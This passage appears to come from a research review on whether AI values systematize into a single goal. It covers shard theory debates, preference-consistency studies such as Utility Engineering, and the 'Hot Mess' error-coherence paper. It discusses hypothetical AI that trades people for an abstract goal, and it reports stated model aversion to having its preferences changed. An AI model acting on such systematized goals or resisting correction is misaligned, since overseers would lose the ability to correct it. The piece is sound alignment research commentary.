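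It is also unclear whether people who claim a master value really have one. Jan Kulveit, another researcher who commented on the post, often doubts it. To Kulveit, many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. On this view, the simple theory describes the person's values without changing them.

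The surviving values are reassuring only if they still influence important decisions. In people, verbal reasoning tends to control the decisions they make slowly and on principle, such as choosing a career or giving away a fortune. An AI whose written reasoning followed a simple theory might likewise let its other values affect small decisions but ignore them in large ones.

### A planner that works out its own purpose

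A year before this exchange, Ruthenis had defended an account much like Ngo's. *Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) describes an agent with a world model, a collection of shard-like heuristics, and a general-purpose planner that develops later in training. The planner cannot read the heuristics directly, so it has to infer what they are for by observing when they activate and by imagining situations to see how they respond.

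For example, someone camping in a forest hears crunching at night and is suddenly alert without knowing why. On reflection, they realize that this reaction helps them avoid ambushes by predators. Once avoiding ambushes is an explicit goal, they can plan for it in ways the original reaction didn't cover, such as camping away from noisy waterfalls, watching for movement in the grass, and teaching their children to do the same.

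The planner then treats the goals it has found as clues to broader goals. "Avoid ambushes", "escape from fights you can't win" and "live where there is plenty of prey" might all become "avoid death". Ruthenis calls this value compilation and gives three main reasons for it: an agent whose heuristics take turns in control works against itself, consulting a long list of values is slow, and broad goals still apply where the old cues are missing.

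In the 2022 version, the agent stops caring about the old goals once it has compiled them. For example, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really values high status, and then happily exchanges the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Ruthenis fears that an AI could similarly decide that it valued people only as an instance of something more abstract, and might then trade them for a better instance.

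Goals that do not fit together stay separate, and the planner weighs them by the strength of the heuristics behind them. If one is always outweighed, the planner suppresses it. The order in which reactions develop also affects the resulting goal. Someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and reads about them for years may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders and find that they are terrified, they might decide that they like spiders from a distance. If the enjoyment, interest and fear had been equally active from the start, they might have concluded only that spiders are quite interesting but unpleasant.

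Turner praised the essay but disagreed with much of it. He saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control to the planner, since in his view shards direct the planner and probably gave rise to it. A shard that values people would not bid for a plan in which people die, even if the plan fitted some abstraction well. Turner also thought that Ruthenis relied too heavily on claims about what training would select for. He doubted that most human caring consists of local norms that fail in unfamiliar situations, since "go home" and "make people happy" apply almost anywhere without being abstract theories.

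Turner asked what the planner would do in an agent with one shard for diamonds and another for ice cream. Ruthenis answered that it would find the rate at which the agent trades one for the other and choose plans that maximize the weighted total. Ruthenis conceded that the agent might want no more than, say, 1,000 ice creams, but argued that it would then maximize its chance of getting all 1,000, or how long it kept them.

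This is also a serious problem for premise 3. An agent can always become slightly more certain of achieving a limited goal, for example by building another freezer and then a guard for the freezer. A limited goal leads to moderate behaviour only if the agent also accepts a limited probability of achieving it, as a true satisficer would.

Ruthenis also weakened the claim. In replying to Turner, Ruthenis no longer argued that a collection of shards would want to compile itself, only that training would build in the habit because it improves performance. By the time of the comments on Ngo's post, Ruthenis had given up that explanation too. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy because this helps them both, but the economy would remain a means to that end. People sometimes forget this and start to pursue the abstract goal for its own sake, though an ideal agent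 would not.

If the later view is right, greater capability might protect an agent's original values. Ngo answered that better understanding often changes the old concept besides adding a new one. Before Darwin, people's rough idea that animals suited their surroundings was mixed up with theology, and afterwards they meant something different by it. An agent that learns what "harm" or "friendship" consists of may have no exact earlier value to preserve. Turner's objection seems strong when a planner obviously discards a value, but weaker when the value changes through a series of small clarifications, each of which the relevant shard supports.

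### Ranking 500 outcomes

None of these arguments establishes how strong the tendency to simplify is, but researchers have measured a related property, the consistency of models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) briefly described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

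They then fitted a utility function to the choices. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The closer such predictions come to choices that were not used in the fitting, the better a single ranking describes the model.

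The fit improved steadily with the models' size and general ability. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

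Two other results are relevant to Ngo's trade-off. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. More capable models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This looks like conservatism, but it is only a stated preference and does not show that they would resist such a change.

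The study is good evidence that stronger models answer this kind of question more consistently, but it doesn't show that their values are becoming simpler. A shopper can rank 500 products without contradiction while weighing price, flavour, nutrition and packaging. A consistent ranking implies fixed exchange rates between values, which a values handshake would produce, but the ranking could combine any number of considerations.

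### Changing the question

Critics soon asked how much the ranking depended on the wording. The most widely reported result was that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic reran some of the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, rewording the question to make clear what the model would give up by choosing each option. The preferences among nations and religions became much weaker.

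The method for calculating exchange rates makes them especially sensitive to small changes. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a given country is *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in their *b* values divided by *a*. When *a* is 0.5, an increase of only 0.35 in that difference roughly doubles the exchange rate. A small wording effect could therefore change the exchange rate a lot without changing the order of the countries.

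Mantas Mazeika said in an online discussion that the exchange rates came much closer to one-to-one when the models could reason before answering. He compared their answers without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements. A model's priorities can evidently change depending on whether it reasons first. Similarly, Trhlik and colleagues found that priorities shift between a news article and a school essay.

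Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. If a model prefers *A* to *B*, it should also prefer an improved version of *A* to *B*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks, they had 100 ladders of seven steps. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. For a given ladder and statement, a model passed only if it chose each step at least as often as the one below it.

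| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Coherence did not always rise with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped in most cases. The models ordered two steps of the same ladder correctly about 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which version was better.

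The test is strict, however, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If each of the six moves up had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, a model would pass about 60% of the time, so the average score is compatible with preferences that mostly move as they should. The test can also be too generous, because a model that always gives the same answer passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score even though its choices hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

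The differences between subjects may be more informative than the averages. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That would fit a model that, like most people, has a fairly unified view of some matters and unreconciled reactions to others.

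Two further studies also found limited consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) inferred models' attitudes to financial risk from the scores they gave to each option. The models were coherent about the economic content of a choice, but features that should have been irrelevant still influenced them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to put prices on what a person would want. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should accept $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to reproduce them. But these were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are better evidence of how well a model reasons with numbers than of what it values.

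### Preferences without motivation

A goal should also affect what an agent does when nobody is asking about the goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write competition entries, such as essays, grant abstracts and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

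The entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. The models did respond somewhat to the sponsor, because entries that would have funded something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

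So a model may rank outcomes consistently without working any harder for the ones at the top. This weakens, but doesn't refute, the inference from *Utility Engineering* to a goal that guides behaviour. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, and Zhou and Ackerman note that another team found preferences did predict models' advice about donations. The results for harmful causes suggest that a trained aversion can affect how a model works even when its general ranking of outcomes does not, as one might expect of a shard that activates only in certain contexts.

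### Random errors and consistent ones

Another way to look for a single goal is to study mistakes. An AI that pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time, while an AI without a stable goal might go wrong differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by running each model at least 30 times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

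error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but only the first makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

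The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be hard, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

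As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a simple optimizer step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

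Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes from this that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that the share of error that comes from variance is weak evidence about a model's goals. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, and a model with very small errors could count as highly incoherent while reliably pursuing something harmful. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that a model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance would be a much better situation, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

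RobertM's point about shares seems right. A weak model with a squared bias of 90 and a variance of 10 has an error-incoherence of 10%. A stronger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an error-incoherence of 75%, yet behaves far more consistently. A rising share may only mean that bias is falling faster than variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the main experiment does not determine which of several conclusions is correct, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

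Another limit of the study matters more for value systematization. Every task had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe training had aimed the models at roughly the right objective. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Ngo is concerned about that kind of case, which a test using science questions with known answers cannot detect.

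Variance in behaviour also doesn't reveal how many values an agent has. Baker's agent has two shards, but its behaviour varies if it chooses in proportion to its bids and doesn't if it always settles on half a doughnut. An agent with one goal and unreliable reasoning would vary too. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes something like this in 11 families of leading models. On tasks where a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, small random departures from the usual successful steps tended to accumulate until it went wrong. On tasks where it always failed, it took the wrong path more consistently. Random errors that accumulate are not a form of restraint, and an AI that made them could do something extreme by accident.

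A more direct test of systematization would follow one family of models through training. If their values are systematizing, fewer separate considerations should be needed to predict their choices, and a value that fits badly with the rest should lose influence even though training has not penalized it. Because Zhou and Ackerman's rankings affected behaviour so little, the test would need long tasks with real consequences for the model's work. It would also need cases where the simpler value conflicts with the older ones, such as when a lie would do some good. A model for which the simpler value is only a convenient summary of the older ones should still hesitate to tell the lie.
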